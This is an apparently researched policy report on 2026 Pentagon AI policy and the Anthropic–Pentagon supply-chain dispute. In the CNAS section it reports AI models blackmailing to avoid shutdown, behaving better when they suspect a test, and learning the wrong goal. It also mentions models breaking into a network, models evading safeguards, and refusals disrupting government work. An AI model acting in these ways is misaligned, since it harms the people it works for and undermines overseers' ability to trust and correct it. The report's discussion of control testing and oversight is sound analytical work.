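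Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rushed rewrite would weaken these rules. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risk if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders would struggle to check how it limits that risk. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive will be revised on a fixed cycle for the first time. Annual reviews suit a technology that changes this fast, but they also give officials a yearly chance to loosen the rules.

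The government had still not published a new version of the 2023 rules in late September, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. No news of one had appeared by early December. The delay is not necessarily bad for safety, because the existing rules remain in force. Congress also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

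But the Pentagon is going ahead with its other plans without waiting for the directive. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' drone programmes together. Its planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not act.

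The Xinhua report also relays a Washington Post story about United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in September. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed passages that would have required that such weapons work predictably and reliably and that humans review targets identified by AI. Trump had demanded reliability from America's own systems in June. The deletions make it harder to believe that the new directive will be stricter than the old one, although a government may reasonably accept a standard at home and oppose an international one that its rivals might ignore.

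### CNAS on misaligned military AI

CNAS calls the urgency of recent policy appropriate, but argues that alignment problems will soon be what holds adoption back, so work on alignment would speed it up. Until recently, models were not good enough for the most valuable military work. As they improve, commanders will gain more by giving them wide access to data and command systems, but only if commanders can trust the models.

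The paper separates misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Engineers can usually improve an unreliable targeting system by making it more capable. But if the system is misaligned and has learned to look for the wrong things, more capability makes it better at finding them. Tests may not reveal the problem. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, and the two were indistinguishable during training.

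Models that can tell they are being tested are even harder to evaluate. In some tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. Pentagon testers who see a model behave well therefore cannot be sure that it will do so in the field.

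Much of this evidence comes from artificial situations. In the most famous one, models in a simulated company could read an executive's emails and often used blackmail to avoid being shut down. CNAS accepts that such a combination of cues is unlikely in real life, and that misbehaviour in actual use had been milder. But its paper came out in March 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into another company's network that July.

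CNAS also thinks misalignment may be more likely in military use. War puts models in situations their training didn't cover, and enemies create more of them on purpose. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while armed forces need them to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help with the use of force, but only when someone with authority has approved it. Training data also includes stories about military AI turning on its operators. These are reasonable suspicions, but CNAS admits there has been little research on whether a military setting changes how a model behaves.

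CNAS's most practical proposal is to assume that a model is misaligned and test the controls around it. A red team would get the same access as the model, such as to email and code repositories, and try to do harm without being caught. Agencies could do this without first solving alignment. They could also do much of it before a new model arrived, which would fit a 30-day deadline. CNAS also recommends buying from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another, and adding alignment to CAISI's work.

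### What practitioners think

For the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 people who work or have worked on national security. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

The respondents supported limits on what AI may do without a human:

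| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command systems | 89% |
| Ban on autonomous military action | 70% |
| Ban on autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| Ban on autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| Ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| Ban on AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

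Respondents named decisions that move too fast for human command as the top military risk, which is nearly the reverse of Hegseth's priority. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. When asked whether operators could regain control of an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, 26% said this would be difficult or impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set up the system.

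Other answers support the Pentagon's push for speed. Respondents saw slow purchasing, poorly organised data and untrained staff as bigger obstacles to military AI than the technology itself. When they ranked weaknesses in America's defences against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response, the most common choice. Many of these practitioners therefore seem to want both faster institutions and firmer limits.

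The survey has two weaknesses. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they may worry about AI more than the average officer does. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also supported the project. However, the survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in, so that incident cannot explain the high estimates of the risk of losing control.

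### The Senate's oversight bill

In October 2026 a Republican, Jim Banks, and a Democrat, Kirsten Gillibrand, proposed a bill that would use the Pentagon's buying power to get more information about the models the department uses. Vincent reports that it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose their security measures, who can access the model weights, and any cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate.

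A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour, counted from when it found the issue to be "material". That leaves some room for delay, because a company could be slow to decide whether strange behaviour was material.

The sponsors seem to want different things from the bill. Banks told Vincent that it would help stop insider threats and protect America's lead, while Gillibrand warned that the Pentagon was moving towards using powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". The bill would partly meet both aims, requiring companies to report theft as well as misbehaviour by their models. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, which is itself a customer trying to adopt AI quickly. The duties that Vincent describes fall on the companies, and the Pentagon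 would not have to disclose its own accidents.

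## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had no part in the Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 because it had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, a term normally applied to suppliers that might sabotage or spy on their customers. Anthropic sued under two laws, won one case and lost the other.

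### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the largely undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. National security customers had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the public one. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system finds a target, decides to attack and fires.

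For some time the Pentagon accepted these two limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two limits.

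Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave reasons for each in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

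Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

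The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered the designation. He also told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

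### The two laws

Hegseth relied on two similar laws with different wording. Both require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
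| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious changes, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious changes, theft of data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Main safeguard | An explanation to Congress of the milder measures considered | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
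| Outcome | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The court upheld the exclusion, 2–1, on 25 September |

Anthropic went to both courts on 9 March, as Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, reported.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. The order covers Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the designation under Section 3252.

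Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment, and the government then had to show that it would have done the same without them. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the limits had been in place for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

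Lin also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting. Michael had warned in his memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. According to evidence the government did not rebut, once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down, or see what users ask it. To replace the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon tests before using.

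The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. This argument is harder to dismiss, since models can behave differently in tests than in use, but the same risk applies equally to any developer. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, but it had no evidence that the company had tried or planned to interfere with military operations.

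The designation also broke the Pentagon's own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating the contract. His office also ran the Barrier Removal Board, so he was responsible for getting AI into use quickly, negotiating with the supplier and judging whether the supplier was dangerous. Michael said his office had taken over AI risk assessments because of its expertise, but the rules had not changed.

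Finally, Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition, because Section 3252 is about covert acts by an adversary and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's majority

The appeals court considered only the exclusion under Section 4713. In April it had refused to suspend that exclusion during the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war.

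In the D.C. Circuit's September opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The judges cited the restrictions on certain tasks that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an operation fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

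On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. On fair procedure, it accepted that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and heard its objections afterwards. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June.

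The different wording of the two laws explains part of the split. "Any person" can include an American company with no hostile aim, whereas "an adversary" hardly can. Lin also had to judge the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which were much broader than the exclusion before the appeals court.

But the judges also read the same events differently. Lin's order describes one of the refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. On the dispute over the operation, Lin found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a remark to a software supplier. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The majority could still reasonably say that a commander should not have to wonder about this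 during a war. But its first reason would count equally against every leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she could "not see any evidence of maliciousness" in Anthropic's conduct, despite Michael's efforts to show it, and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao had instead asked whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

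The lack of malice matters because of how the 2018 law is worded. It covers anyone who might sabotage a product, maliciously change it, steal data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. Read that way, the phrase covers only other hostile acts, and a company that openly says what it will not sell falls outside it. If the phrase has its everyday meaning, it can cover a developer that builds in restrictions for honest reasons. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words suggest it had other threats in mind.

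The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading leaves contractors less certain of what might count as a supply chain risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are limited evidence,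 because full appeals courts seldom rehear cases.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Under Lin's ruling, other agencies may buy Claude, and military contractors may use it for unrelated work.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon's main argument is that Anthropic lacks the authority to restrict the military's lawful uses of its AI. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that limit them, but nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of something essential reserves control over its lawful uses. Thayer, who filed a brief for the Pentagon's side, accepts that a company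 may criticise the government or decline its business.

As a practical example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the Pentagon was right to object, because an officer with minutes to respond to an attack cannot wait for a company to answer a call.

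Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". It claimed only the right to say what its product was fit for. An aircraft maker can set a maximum safe altitude without taking command of the air force. The comparison works well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic mainly objected that Claude would make mistakes.

It works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic was also making a political judgement that current law protects Americans too little. Many people agree, but in a democracy Congress is supposed to settle that question, and a company's contract is a poor substitute for a law. The limit would also last only as long as Anthropic chose to keep it, and the government can always buy from a company with fewer scruples. On the other hand, "any lawful use" gives no extra protection where the law is out of date.

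Anthropic's limits were also a weaker check than either side's language suggested. In Claude Gov, they were only written terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model, so it would have had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its word. Since June, a presidential memorandum has separately barred companies from being able to disable systems the military depends on.

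### Was Claude safe enough for those uses?

Even if the Pentagon is right about who should decide, it could still make a dangerous decision. Neither court ruled on whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets or monitor a population.

Katsas and Amodei both worried about Claude's reliability, but Katsas feared that it would refuse when it should act, while Amodei feared that it would act when it should not. Changing the contract fixes neither problem, because it alters what the customer may do with the model without changing the model. Engineers could measure both failures in realistic trials, and might find that reducing one increases the other.

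False alarms are a bigger problem for mass surveillance than for the nuclear classifier. If the government used it on the whole US population, a hypothetical model that flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 340,000 people, whether a general, a judge or a company approved it.

"Lawful" is not a safety standard either, because the Pentagon can revise or waive many of its own rules on testing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks, and officials had praised its performance. But the Pentagon was using Claude under the two limits, so that experience is weak evidence of how Claude would behave without them.

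Anthropic was not an independent safety authority, because it wanted the Pentagon's business and could do no more than decline to sell. But it knew in detail how its models fail, and it gave up valuable work by acting on that knowledge. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. His rule requires "any lawful use" wording, so the eight companies that reached agreements in May presumably accepted some form of it.

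OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information published and Lin's order describes, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the Pentagon said they had agreed on a "safety layer". He called it "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, because he was a competitor who had just lost the contract. His description is fair if the layer cannot block anything. If it can block requests, it might restrain the military more than Anthropic's unenforceable clauses did, but it would also create the risk that worried Katsas, that a model would stop working during an operation.

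Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, speaking only for themselves.

### Security or politics?

The Pentagon's claim that it needed the designation is weaker because it had other suppliers. If it distrusted Anthropic, it could have stopped buying Claude, and Lin stressed that it still could. The government answered that this would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' products. Lin noted that Michael had not raised this problem in his memo and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

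The order to contractors is even harder to explain as a security measure. It would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. Trump's ban likewise covered agencies with no role in defence, such as the housing finance regulator. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the contractor order and stopped defending it, but by late August it had not withdrawn the order or agreed to a court order against it.

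The Pentagon's other dealings with Anthropic do not fit a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, which would be odd if he believed an enemy might have tampered with it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

In April the government began working with Anthropic on Mythos. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using the model. Officials could justify keeping Claude out of combat systems by arguing that a refusal matters less when an analyst is looking for software flaws than when a unit is under fire. But an agency that truly expected Anthropic to plant hidden faults would not give the company's newest model such sensitive work. The June export directive on Fable 5 rested on the opposite fear, that foreigners would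 find Anthropic's models too useful.

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon was not retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule applied to every supplier and came weeks before Amodei's public refusal, so the Pentagon did not invent the demand to punish a critic. The government also argued that it would not have kept negotiating if its real complaint had been Anthropic's speech. Lin concluded instead that officials wanted to punish the company publicly and then quietly make a deal. The designation may also have been a bargaining tool, which would explain why Hegseth threatened it before the deadline and why talks continued afterwards.

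There is therefore a reasonable security case for the demand, and for excluding suppliers from combat systems if they reject it. The security case for the label is weak, and there is almost none for the wider bans, which look like an attempt to make an example of Anthropic.

Making an example of a company can affect safety beyond one contract. Lin's order cites 38 employees of major AI companies who warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. Developers are often the first to learn that a model is unfit for some task. After seeing Anthropic lose business for saying so, other companies may keep their doubts private or understate them. The Pentagon would then depend more on its own testers to find faults, and it has had fewer of them since Hegseth's cuts.
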